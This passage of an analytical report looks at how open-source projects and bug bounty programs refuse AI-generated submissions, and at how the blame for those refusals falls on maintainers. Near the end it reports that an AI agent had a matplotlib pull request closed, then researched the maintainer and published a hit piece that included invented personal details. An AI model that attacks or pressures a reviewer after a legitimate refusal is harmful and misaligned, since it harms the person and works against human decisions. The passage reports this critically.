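curl changed its channel again instead. Since 26 October, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), reporters must post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and only high and critical ones stay private. The team could quickly place more than 90% of the submissions of recent years below high severity. Stenberg doesn't expect the change to reduce the work, but hopes that more people will share it. He accepts that attackers can read the reports too.

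This makes refusing a security report more like closing a pull request. A maintainer labels each report "ASSESS" and later gives it a severity, or "NONE" if it is an ordinary bug. Anyone can watch and comment, and Stenberg promises that the team can reconsider if someone makes a convincing argument. That helps correct mistakes, but it also gives a disappointed reporter a reason to keep arguing.

The first large test came in November, when curl received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanner, which a curl maintainer had asked to have run on the project. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed 5 and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 claims identified real problems, but nearly all of those overstated the severity.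 curl had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate is hard to compare with earlier rates.

### Ridicule as a penalty

Websites can publish a file called security.txt that tells researchers how to report flaws. *Vulnerability management and Open Source* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces curl's January 2026 version in full. In it, the curl team offers no rewards of any kind and threatens to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time on "crap reports".

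The rule about money treats everyone alike, and the team can apply it without considering the reporter. Ridicule requires a team member to decide that a particular report is crap and then publicly mock its sender. Ghostty's denouncement list also singles people out, but a project can keep that list without comment.

In the January letter to his mailing list, Stenberg explained that he thinks he has a right to be angry with people who waste the team's time. He also believes that exposing and mocking them is one of the better ways to teach everyone else never to report a flaw they don't understand and can't reproduce.

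Stenberg wrote this after a long discussion with someone he had ridiculed, who insisted that he had "ruined their professional life" with his language and by posting a link to the report on Mastodon. He thought this was exaggerated, because he knew only the person's hacker alias and not their name, sex or continent. But the conversation reminded him that such reporters are often ordinary people misled by AI who may learn from the experience. He wrote that the next one might be a teenager who had made a single mistake.

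The reporter complained about Stenberg, not about curl's rule. This is a single case that only Stenberg has described, but it shows how a personal penalty can make the person who imposes it the subject of the dispute. Ridicule is also a doubtful deterrent, for the same reason that bans are.

In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that he can't help taking criticism of curl personally, because he made many of the decisions himself and much of the world regards the project as his.

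curl's disclosure policy sets a gentler standard. If the team rejects a report, it explains why. It publishes every report once it has dealt with it, valid or not, so publication alone no longer singles anyone out. The policy also asks reporters to write briefly in their own "human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations.

### Refusing by origin, refusing by quality and not paying

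A program can respond to a flood of AI-assisted reports in three ways, and each leaves the reporter something different to dispute.

| Response | What a reporter can still dispute | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse reports made with AI | Whether AI was involved | Real flaws that AI found stay open |
| Refuse reports without working proof | Whether the proof works and the harm is real | Real flaws that are hard to demonstrate |
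| Stop paying for reports | Nothing about payment | Some skilled researchers stop looking |

Bans on AI-generated bug reports are rarer than headlines suggest. In March 2026, CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google's reward program for open-source software would no longer accept AI-generated submissions. Google's statement, quoted in Briefly's article of the same title, is narrower. In it, Google complains about AI reports that invent how an attacker could trigger a flaw, and requires "higher-quality proof" for certain tiers of the program. One acceptable proof is to reproduce the flaw with OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source programs with malformed input. Another is a patch that the affected project has already merged, which means the project's maintainers have done part of the judging for Google.

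The Linux kernel's documentation now tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as already public, according to daily.dev's *Linux kernel adds documentation for what qualifies as a security bug*. Reporters can't use the private channel for these bugs, but the bugs may still be fixed. Willy Tarreau, who wrote the documentation and also maintains the networking program HAProxy, told Stenberg and others that keeping such flaws secret was pointless because someone else with the same widely available tools could publish them the next day.

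Most programs now ask for proof. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub welcomes AI tools in its own bounty program but requires a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. It considers a report incomplete if it only argues that something "could lead to" harm. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google now prefers short reports for Android and Chrome, with little more than a way to reproduce the bug.

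A triager can run a demonstration and see whether it works, so this test is much easier to apply than one about AI use. The test also works better as AI tools improve. Stenberg finds that AI is good at producing demonstrations, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work. The triager must still judge how much the flaw matters. In Stenberg's experience, both AI and human reporters are bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, and the November scan was wrong about this far more often than about whether a problem existed.

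Projects can write down some of this judgement in advance. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says developers will not process a security report that doesn't state which versions are affected. Tarreau's *Documentation*, a patch to the same instructions, warned that AI-assisted reports nobody has checked by hand "may be ignored". curl keeps a long list of problems it doesn't count as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks, flaws in its test code and most crashes that a malicious server can cause. It also closes low- and medium-severity reports without action if they affect only releases more than three years old. Triagers can look up a release date, but they still have to judge whether a leak is small.

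A list like this can prevent a refusal. *Not a Security Issue* describes an AI scanner that read curl's exclusions and applied them to its own findings. It found that a 150,000-line settings file could crash curl, but classed the problem as an ordinary bug because an attacker would need the victim to run curl with the attacker's settings, so no maintainer had to turn the finding down. One user also had the impression that the scanner produced less noise on curl than in comparable runs on projects without a written policy.

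**Reward.** A program that pays nobody doesn't have to explain to a particular reporter why they get nothing. Reporters have no money to gain by disputing a flaw's severity or threatening the triager. Of the three responses, only this one leaves no individual payment decision to argue about, but someone must still decide whether the reported flaw is real.

People dispute that decision even when no money is at stake. On 10 February 2026, ten days after the bounty ended, MITRE told curl that a reporter was disputing curl's decision on a bug from the previous December. curl had fixed the bug but given it no CVE number, because an attack would have required a web address that the normal address system can't look up. MITRE asked for curl's reasons in February, May and June, and Stenberg's team sent much the same answer each time. On 24 June, MITRE agreed with curl and called the decision final.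 It was the first such dispute since curl began assigning its own CVE numbers, and curl had published 57 vulnerabilities in that time.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies support and that had paid curl's rewards for years, also stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne, which announced the pause, as saying that AI-assisted research finds flaws faster than before, which has upset the balance with open-source projects' capacity to fix them. The quoted statement contains no complaint about slop, and better reports would make the problem it describes worse.

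Programs can also reduce rewards without ending them. GitHub now gives company merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a small improvement but show no significant risk. Google cut some individual payments, though it expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

### What HackerOne and Bugcrowd enforce

HackerOne encourages AI at every stage of research. Its *Code of Conduct* makes researchers fully responsible for what they submit and forbids "hackbots", automated systems that look for flaws, from operating without a person. A human expert must investigate and confirm each finding before submission, and HackerOne may punish the operator if the system misbehaves. This is a human-in-the-loop rule, but triagers rarely need to establish whether a person was involved, because they can close any report as "Not Applicable" if it has no working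 proof, can't be reproduced or shows no real impact.

People who send large numbers of unverified reports get the same series of penalties as for harassment: a final warning, then a 12-month ban, then a permanent one.

According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), HackerOne's volume in the third quarter of 2026 was 130% higher than a year earlier. Lee, who runs the company's operations, dates the AI-driven surge to February 2026 and calls January the "human-only" era. That label can't be right for every program, since curl was already counting AI slop on HackerOne in 2025.

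AI agents now process close to half of HackerOne's reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and non-vulnerabilities. By the company's own measurements, they are at least as accurate as its analysts on these simpler decisions. If the researcher comments on an automatic closure, the report goes back to a person. This protects researchers whose reports were wrongly closed, but it also means that a refusal stays impersonal only until someone objects, and an AI agent could be set to object every time.

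Queues at its competitor Bugcrowd grew by more than 334% in three weeks in 2026, and the company responded with rules based partly on counting invalid reports. Anyone who submits ten or more must prove their identity before sending another report. After ten invalid reports in a row, Bugcrowd reviews the account and may suspend it for 30 days if the cause was unchecked AI output. Accounts that "farm" submissions face a permanent ban, which their owners can appeal only by proving that an individual runs the account. A moderator who applies the threshold of ten can cite a number, although that number depends on a triager's judgement of each report.

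Bugcrowd also linked some of the accounts to security companies that appeared to be training AI systems on its decisions. These companies sent thin reports from several accounts and used each verdict as a signal of what counts as a valid finding. A refusal wouldn't discourage them, because they learn from it, and they probably learn more from a carefully explained rejection than from a short one.

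### Threats and other pressure on triagers

A security reporter can put more pressure on a project than someone with a rejected pull request, because the reporter may know how to attack the software. HackerOne's *Misconduct* page lists demanding a reward in exchange for details of a flaw, threatening to tell the media about an unfixed flaw if no bounty is offered, and hinting at further vulnerabilities that the reporter will reveal only after payment. In each case, the reporter is trying to get the program to pay. HackerOne permanently bans researchers for a first offence of extortion. It also forbids them from contacting a program's staff about a report outside HackerOne unless the program has allowed it, which gives triagers some protection from being pursued elsewhere.

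Those prohibitions don't record incidents, so they can't show how often triagers face threats or whether the threats follow a refusal. Stenberg documents milder pressure: reporters who go to "extreme efforts" to insist on a finding, the appeal to MITRE, and the complaint from the person he had mocked. In that last case, it was the maintainer who had taken the dispute to social media.

Since the summer of 2026, HackerOne has required people to verify their identity before they submit to a program that pays bounties, so it should be able to hold a person responsible for a threat even when an agent wrote it. Programs that pay nothing remain open to unverified reporters. A project that drops its rewards, as curl did, therefore gives reporters less reason to argue, but it may know less about who sent any threats it still receives.

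## Whether citing a rule moves the blame among people

A reviewer who cites a written rule may hope that people will blame the rule for the refusal and leave the reviewer alone. That hope rests on an argument with three steps:

1. People blame whoever they think chose an outcome they dislike.
2. By citing a rule, a reviewer shows that the choice was not the reviewer's.
3. People therefore blame the rule, or whoever adopted it.

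Experiments support the first step well. The second depends on how much the rule left for the reviewer to decide. There is little evidence for the third, because most experiments give people another person to blame rather than a written rule.

### Excuses and anger

In 1987 the psychologist Bernard Weiner and colleagues reported that an excuse reduces anger when it names a cause outside the speaker's control. A guest who misses dinner because the car broke down usually faces less anger than one who didn't feel like coming.

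Children also expect controllable causes to provoke more anger. In *Perceptions of controllability and anticipated anger*, Yirmiya and Weiner asked 90 children, in groups averaging about five, seven and ten years old, why someone might not have kept a social engagement. The children then rated how controllable their own reasons and six standard ones were, and how much anger each would cause. All three age groups showed this pattern.

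Weiner, in *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, calls the link between perceived control and emotion "definitively replicable". Much of the supporting evidence, however, is about helping rather than excuses. Reisenzein (2014) cites a count of 39 studies with nearly 8,000 participants that mostly supported Weiner's model, in which people get angry at someone whose trouble was avoidable and are then less willing to help.

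A policy is an unusual excuse because, unlike a car breaking down, it is something people chose: a project's members wrote it and can change it. Projects do revise these policies, so a refused contributor can reasonably think "you could have decided otherwise". The project may have had that choice even if the maintainer who closed the pull request did not. Citing the policy will reduce anger at the maintainer only if the contributor sees this difference.

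### Punishing the person who made the final choice

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame by letting students in Zurich punish each other. Groups of four divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the first two players 9 points each and the other two 1 point each. The first player could also hand the decision to the second player, who then had to choose. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take away as many as seven from the others.

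Bartling and Fischbacher also ran versions in which the first player could delegate only to a die, or could reach the unfair split only by delegating. The table shows the average punishment after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
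| The same, but the first player could not have chosen it directly | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The first player delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The first two rows are good evidence that people punish others for choosing an unfair split. The second player gained the same amount from the split in both cases, but lost almost four points after choosing it and less than one point when someone else had chosen it.

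The first players seem to have expected this, since the share who delegated rose from 17% when nobody could punish them to 56% when somebody could. The pattern lasted in another version, where students played ten rounds with changing partners and the punishers did not learn to hold the delegating player more responsible.

These results are less encouraging for maintainers than they may seem. People who adopt a policy and leave others to apply it resemble the first player. A maintainer who decides that a pull request is "mostly generated by LLMs with little human input" resembles the second player after delegation, who received most of the punishment. A rule that needs this much interpretation could protect the people who adopted it and leave the maintainer with the blame. The maintainer resembles the second player who lost just 0.75 points only if the rule left no real choice.

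Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that even a passive intermediary can protect the person who made a decision from punishment. In the experiment, an outside player could punish someone for keeping money from the poorest player. Outsiders punished less when an intermediary stood between the two, even if the intermediary decided nothing and the poorest player ended up with less. According to the appendix, participants took all four roles in turn.

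Coffman's explanation is that the intermediary puts distance between the wrongdoer and the result. Maintainers put the same kind of distance between a contributor and the people who wrote a policy. The experiment can't show whether the intermediary takes the blame instead, because the outsiders could punish only the person who had kept the money.

### Blaming a procedure

The test with the die is the closest to blaming a rule, because a die, like a rule, is not a person. Everyone knew that the die would produce the unfair split 40% of the time. First players who used it and got that result lost 2.98 points in punishment, while those who chose the unfair split themselves in the same version lost 4.64. Delegating to a die therefore reduced punishment by 36%, compared with 69% for delegating to a person.

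The second player, who had no say, lost only 0.68 points when the die was unfair. So an impersonal procedure seems to have removed some of the blame without moving it to anyone else, but most of it stayed with the person who chose the procedure.

A policy differs from a die in ways that could make this effect larger or smaller. The people who wrote a policy decided which submissions to exclude, so contributors have someone else to blame, whereas nobody decided how the die would land. The first player chose to roll the die, but a maintainer who joined after the project adopted its policy did not choose the policy and might receive less blame. A maintainer who enforces it against one patch and ignores it for another has made a choice much like the first player's decision to roll.

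In *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors*, Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder (2017) report a similar result from an experiment in which a powerful buyer traded with one of two sellers and could either dictate the price or hold a competitive auction. Sellers punished the buyer significantly less for a low price set by the auction than for the same price dictated by the buyer. Because sellers take part in the auction, they may hold themselves or their rival partly responsible for the price. Contributors have no comparable part in a project's policy unless the project invited outsiders to comment on it.

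### How much a rule leaves open

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a way to calculate responsibility. An unfair outcome has some probability before anyone acts and a probability of 100% once it has happened. Each person is responsible for the share of that increase that their action caused. This measure predicted punishment in their experiments better than measures based on how unequal the outcome was or how unkind a player's intentions seemed.

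The same calculation applies to a hypothetical project whose maintainers would refuse 60% of AI-generated pull requests from strangers if they had no AI policy. With a policy, the probability of refusal is *p* before a maintainer has looked at a particular pull request. The people who adopted the policy raised the probability from 60% to *p*, and a maintainer who refuses the pull request raises it from *p* to 100%. The maintainer's share of the responsibility is therefore (100 − *p*) / (100 − 60).

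| Policy | Probability of refusal before anyone looks (*p*) | Share of those who adopted it | Maintainer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pull requests | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No AI-generated content | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| No low-value submissions | 70% | 25% | 75% |
| No policy | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why a policy that mostly restates the maintainer's judgement gives little protection from blame. If a maintainer would probably have accepted the patch under the low-value rule but refused it anyway, the contributor has good reason to blame the maintainer.

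Blame depends on the contributor's own estimate of *p*. Someone who has watched maintainers waive a rule for their friends will estimate a lower *p* and hold the maintainer more responsible. A maintainer who wrote the policy alone bears both shares of the blame. Daniel Stenberg, for example, has made many of curl's decisions himself, so citing curl's rules shifts little of the blame away from him.

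### What Reddit users thought of removals

On the discussion site Reddit, volunteer moderators remove posts that break the rules of their community, called a subreddit. Like open-source maintainers, they turn away strangers' work, often under a written rule. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 people a few hours after moderators had removed their posts.

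Among surveyed Reddit users whose posts had been removed, about 60% disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. In their written answers, 37% said they didn't know why they had lost the post. Another 42% of all participants had not noticed the removal until the researchers contacted them, so a silent refusal can go undetected on Reddit. GitHub, by contrast, shows contributors when someone closes their pull request.

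Jhaver and colleagues then looked at what was associated with seeing a removal as fair. In the table, a positive number means people who reported the item were more likely to see the removal as fair. The numbers come from several statistical models, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| What the user reported | Association with seeing the removal as fair |
|---|---|
| Received an explanation | +0.38 |
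| Had expected the removal | +0.33 |
| Learned something new from the explanation | +0.20 |
| Found the rules clear | +0.17 |
| Noticed that the subreddit had rules | +0.07 |
| Spent longer writing the post | −0.12 |
| Read the rules just before posting | −0.31 |

Receiving an explanation mattered more than knowing that a rule existed, which made little difference. A maintainer who closes a pull request without comment therefore gains very little from having a policy in the repository. Clear rules also helped, and a limit on open pull requests is clearer than a ban on "substantial" AI use.

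The negative figure for reading the rules is surprising, and the study's abstract describes the opposite relationship. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that some users found the rules too subjective or difficult to follow, and others complained that moderators had removed posts that complied. Such users would have reason to reject the argument's second step, because someone who reads a rule, tries to follow it and still loses a post may conclude that the moderator's interpretation decided the removal.

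The same reaction is likely under a vague AI policy. A contributor who reads a human-in-the-loop rule, checks every line and is still refused has more grounds to blame the maintainer than someone who never knew about the rule.

Whether a person or a bot explained the removal made no detectable difference. Of the 360 people who received an explanation, half thought it came from a bot and a fifth from a human moderator. Jhaver and colleagues note that moderators often paste prepared text, so the two kinds of message may look alike. LLVM's fixed reply could likewise make a maintainer's comment read like a bot's.

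This was a survey, so it can't establish that explanations made people see removals as fair. People who accept a removal may also remember the rules as clearer. Jhaver and colleagues asked about fairness, which is related to blame but doesn't show whom a user held responsible. A user who thinks a refusal is unfair may blame the rule, and one who thinks the rule is fair may still resent the moderator's tone.

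A moderator's explanation for removing a post also significantly affects how other users who see it behave, according to *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023). A public refusal that states its reason may therefore teach later contributors about the rule, even if it does not satisfy the person who received it. A study of 32 million Reddit posts, summarized in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, also found that explanations often inform users about a community's norms.

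### Named moderators, team accounts and bots

A newer and much larger study suggests that the source of a refusal does matter, at least for what people do next. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, comparing bots, personal accounts and "modteam" accounts, which represent a subreddit's moderators without naming any of them.

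Each user received two scores between 0 and 1, based on their later posts. One was for *self-censorship*, a lasting drop in posting, and the other was for *compliance*, meaning the user neither withdrew nor kept breaking rules.

| Removal by | Self-censorship compared with bots | Compliance compared with bots |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account | 0.072 higher | 0.045 lower |
| Team account | 0.085 higher | 0.078 lower |

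Bots did best on both measures. Zhou and colleagues think users see a bot as applying a rule without judging them. A team account also hides the individual moderator, but users withdrew slightly more after hearing from a team account than from a personal one. Zhou and colleagues suggest team accounts seem neither clearly human nor automated, so users feel they have nobody to appeal to.

If this is right, a maintainer who uses the project's name instead of their own might seem more distant but no more neutral. But the bots also handled easier cases. About 55% of their removals were for failing account requirements, such as a minimum account age or number of votes from other users, compared with 15% of removals by personal accounts. The bots' advantage appeared in every category of violation, but bots may have handled the clearest cases within each one.

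Longer explanations were followed by more rule-breaking, especially when the complaint was about quality or harmful content. Reasoned explanations worked better for formatting errors, which the user could correct. Very few users in any group kept breaking rules, so these differences may have little practical importance. Still, they suggest that briefly explaining a requirement the contributor can meet may be more useful than defending a judgement about quality at length.

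Zhou and colleagues observed behaviour and did not ask anyone whom they blamed. A user who stops posting may accept the rule, resent the moderator or have lost interest. Reddit loses something when a user withdraws, but an open-source maintainer may be relieved to hear no more from someone who sent slop. If the maintainer wrongly suspected a newcomer, the project loses something too.

### When "it's our policy" sounds like an excuse

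People in authority have long tried to shift blame to others. Bartling and Fischbacher quote Machiavelli's advice that princes should leave unpopular measures to others, and mention a consulting firm that advertised temporary executives who could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that permanent managers would start "untainted". In both examples, the person who carries out the decision takes the blame for the person in charge, whereas a maintainer who cites a policy wants the blame to pass to whoever set the policy.

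Governments that borrow from the International Monetary Fund are a closer parallel. According to Bartling and Fischbacher, the economist Roland Vaubel argued in 1986 that these governments can avoid responsibility for painful measures because the Fund imposes them as conditions. Maintainers of a small project might also avoid blame by adopting the policy of a foundation the project belongs to, since contributors could then blame the foundation. Citing a policy works less well when a project's three maintainers wrote it together.

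In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes following fixed procedures, rather than using discretion, as one way officials avoid blame. He also warns that such strategies can fail or backfire. A reviewer who follows a rule when the result is absurd may be blamed for refusing to think, and the contributor can then complain about both the rule and the reviewer who used it to avoid responsibility.

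People know that excuses can be tactical. Juvonen discusses excuse-making as one of the strategies students use to manipulate how classmates and teachers react to them. A contributor who suspects that a maintainer just disliked the patch may see the policy as a tactical excuse. This is easier to suspect if the maintainer cites a rule about AI without saying what in the patch broke it.

Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gonçalves and colleagues in which directing users to generic community guidelines reduced perceived fairness, while transparent explanations improved trust. Giving a contributor only a link to a long AI policy is similar to directing them to generic guidelines. Naming the clause and the fact that triggered it gives the contributor something specific to check.

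*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that separates the fairness of a code review's outcome from the fairness of its procedures, its personal treatment of the contributor and the information it provides. A rule can make procedures more consistent, and citing it can provide information. But citing it doesn't make a rude maintainer polite or change the outcome for a contributor who wanted the patch merged.

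### What a rule does for the maintainer

Maintainers' own accounts mostly describe how hard it is to refuse a submission. When Reid Kleckner presented a revised LLVM policy in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, he said he wanted to let contributors benefit from LLMs while giving maintainers "a useful policy tool for pushing back against unwanted contributions". In a show of hands at a round table during an LLVM developers' meeting, most people had said they wanted to use such tools. Without a policy, a maintainer who objected to AI-written work could therefore seem to be objecting to something colleagues liked.

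One reviewer in that discussion found it hard to object to long AI-written descriptions because the objection felt subjective. The reviewer also admitted that objecting was awkward because they often asked contributors for *more* detail. With an agreed rule, such a reviewer can call a description unacceptable without first defending a personal preference about length.

Linebender, a group that develops graphics software in the programming language Rust, writes that LLMs are good at imitating contributors who have put in a lot of effort, so maintainers "often feel pressured to give the benefit of the doubt" and provide more detailed feedback than the submitter's effort deserves. Its policy is that people shouldn't ask others to read text that takes longer to read than it took to create.

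A conscientious maintainer may feel the pressure that Linebender describes even when no contributor is angry, such as while reading a polished pull request from someone who has not yet replied to anything. The rule then helps by giving the maintainer permission to stop, whatever the contributor later thinks.

Delegation experiments provide some evidence of this kind of relief. Bartling and Fischbacher cite work by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which delegation produced more unfair outcomes. The explanation was that the delegator felt less responsible, while the person who received the decision felt they were only carrying out orders. A maintainer who feels less responsible may find it easier to refuse both slop and good patches that a bad rule excludes.

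Relief from guilt and blame would address only part of what exhausts maintainers, because the following complaints are not about being blamed for a refusal. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected accounts from Reddit, blogs and a mailing list for people who mentor new contributors. One mentor had enjoyed reviewing beginners' mistakes because they reflected a real effort to learn, but now felt that reviewing was "free work for robots". Another reported that several groups within the Python project were taking a year off because of burnout. A Godot maintainer, in a post that Raskin and colleagues cite, called slop pull requests "increasingly draining and demoralizing".

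Refusals have also become more common for the contributors projects know least. Afroz and colleagues compared pull requests to 294 popular repositories in 2025 with a forecast based on the previous two years. The merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than forecast. Afroz and colleagues attribute the gap to low-quality AI-generated work, though a forecast can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes that year.

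They then asked 229 people involved in open source which responses their projects were likely to adopt. The most popular were automatic quality checks (73%) and closing submissions without review if they had obvious warning signs (71%). Fewer expected to adopt an AI policy adapted to the project's purpose (60%). These answers suggest people want to avoid spending time on bad submissions, but they don't measure how much people care about blame.

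Projects publish similar reasons for their policies. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, found policies meant to protect maintainers' attention, keep contributors accountable, preserve meaningful review discussion, address legal and quality concerns, and help newcomers learn. Robles and German do not list protecting maintainers from blame among these aims. It may still be a benefit, but projects don't seem to adopt AI policies mainly for that reason.

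### Measuring blame before and after a policy

No published study appears to measure blame or stress in projects before and after they adopt an AI policy. The closest evidence comes from Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026), who, according to Rahman and colleagues, found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use, richer interaction during review and different code quality. Richer interaction could mean that contributors understood refusals better, or that maintainers had to answer more arguments about them.

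Researchers have had little time to study this, since most of the dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues found date from 2026. A simple before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret. If maintainers felt less stressed after adopting a policy, it might be because fewer people sent slop, closing it took less time, or contributors no longer blamed them. A project might also adopt a policy during a surge of submissions that would have subsided anyway.

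Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code-review experience and found that they did not treat AI authorship as a sufficient reason to reject a pull request. Respondents wanted to know whether the pull request had a limited scope, a clear rationale, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it after the merge. Reviewers who work this way will still judge individual submissions in projects with written rules, so a study would need to record whether each refusal rested on a rule or on the reviewer's assessment.

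A project could test the wording more directly. After deciding to close a pull request, maintainers would be randomly assigned to send either a personal explanation or one that cites the policy. Contributors would later rate the fairness of the decision and, separately, how responsible they considered the maintainer, the project and whoever wrote the policy. Random assignment would prevent maintainers from skewing the answers by saving the policy for the worst submissions. If citing the policy lowered the maintainer's responsibility score and raised the project's, that would be evidence that blame had moved. If the maintainer's score fell and nobody else's rose, the result would look more like the one with the die, with some of the blame disappearing.

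## Two agents that attacked people after a refusal under a rule

The experiments on blame all involved people. In February and March 2026, two AI agents had their work refused under a rule, and each then published complaints about the volunteers who had enforced it. The first had sent code to matplotlib and the second had written articles for Wikipedia. Both admitted to being AI, so nobody had to guess whether the work was AI-generated.

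### A pull request for a beginner's issue

People download Matplotlib about 130 million times a month. The project merged 936 pull requests between 14 December 2024 and 11 June 2026, or about 12 a week, according to Matplotlib's *GitHub statistics for 3.11.0*. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who review them.

Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib would run slightly faster if it used a different function to combine lists of numbers. He described the problem and its solution in a GitHub issue and measured the gain. He later explained that this took longer than making the change himself would have, but he deliberately left it for a newcomer, and the issue was labeled "good first issue".

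On 10 February, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to resolve the issue. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, whose website described it as a "scientific coding specialist". The agent replaced the slower function in three places where it had checked that this was safe. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves the start of the pull request's description, which lists the new function's times as 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63 in one test (36% less) and 27.67 instead of 36.47 in another (24% less). These were Shambaugh's own measurements, which the agent took from the issue.

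Shambaugh closed the pull request with a short comment, writing that the contributor was an OpenClaw agent, according to its website, and that, based on the project's discussion of the issue, "this issue is intended for human contributors". The comment included no opinion of the code.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the closure routine under matplotlib's human-in-the-loop policy for new code. The reason was impersonal, but the comment and the closure were both under his name. Even Willison (2026), a sympathetic outsider, summarized the refusal in *12th February 2026* as "Scott closed it."

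### How the agent turned a rule into one man's decision

The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", on its website and linked to the post from the closed pull request. It wrote that the reviewer, Scott Shambaugh, had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". This claim left out the project's discussion and made the rule look like Shambaugh's own decision.

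The agent attributed the refusal to personal motives, writing that Shambaugh felt threatened by an AI that could do his work, was insecure, and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It called the refusal prejudice and discrimination. According to Shambaugh, it also searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

The agent's main evidence was Shambaugh's own record. It had used GitHub's command-line tool to look up his contributions and found at least seven merged pull requests that improved performance, including one that made some code 25% faster. The agent called it hypocrisy that the project had merged this change but closed the agent's own, which had a 36% gain. But the maintainers had reserved the issue so that a newcomer could learn from it, regardless of the size of the speedup. Shambaugh had also found and measured the 36% gain himself.

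A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), logs what the agent had done. By its account, two hours passed between submitting the code and the "full-on public battle". The log includes the search commands under the comment "Research the target" and describes the first post under the heading "Counterattack". It quotes Shambaugh's reason for the closure correctly and adds: "No technical review. Purely based on contributor identity."

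The agent had therefore recorded an impersonal reason for the refusal in its own notes, but it attacked the person anyway. In the log, it treated that reason as an admission of discrimination. A rule against all AI-generated submissions is open to this complaint in a way that a rejection for poor quality is not.

In the log, the agent also planned to watch for a response from Shambaugh, consider appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". The possible appeal implies that other maintainers could have a say in the decision, even though the agent's first post had blamed only Shambaugh.

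Perhaps Shambaugh's refusal would have been harder to recast as a personal decision if he had linked to a formal policy. His closing comment instead pointed to the discussion of an issue he had written himself, so a reader could easily confuse the project's rule with his preference.

### "In line with our policy"

Shambaugh replied in the pull request's thread that "Closing this PR was in line with our policy", and referred to an explanation by another maintainer, timhoffm, of why the project reserves some issues for new contributors. He added that speed was only one of the project's goals, alongside a manageable review burden, trust and a healthy community.

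The reply used the words "our policy" and "our decisions", so it now presented the refusal as the project's. Shambaugh told the agent that anyone who disagreed with a decision should first leave a comment asking for an explanation. He wrote that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would wait to see how the situation developed. He also wrote that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct, and he asked agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy.

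In his blog post, Shambaugh says he wrote the reply mostly for future agents that would read the page. That helps explain why he answered so patiently and at such length, since few maintainers could do this for every refused agent.

The agent apologized for its behaviour in the thread and in another post. This doesn't show that citing the policy worked, because the reply that cited it also called the attack "wholly inappropriate" and mentioned a ban, and other people were criticizing the agent too. The agent kept submitting code to other projects. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that the dispute spread widely online and that the maintainers locked the thread.

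The maintainers later discussed the change itself and concluded that the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth the effort. They would not have merged the code from anyone. One reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by refusing the pull request for this reason rather than because of who sent it.

That might have worked, but Shambaugh could not have given this reason on 10 February without first doing the review the rule was meant to spare him. An agent that can use a maintainer's merged pull requests to accuse them of hypocrisy could probably make a similar accusation after a technical refusal, for example by pointing to fragile optimizations that the project had accepted from people.

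### Which policy applied on 10 February

Two days after the pull request, Larson wrote in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* (2026) that matplotlib publishes a clear policy on generative AI and that closing the pull request had followed it. Larson works on the security of the Python ecosystem and was not involved in the dispute. The policy's wording at the time is harder to establish because matplotlib has changed it several times. The table compares four versions of the project's contributing guide.

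| Version | What it asks of people who use AI | Agents | AI on beginner issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | "Be wary" of posting AI output as comments; understand and explain the change | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
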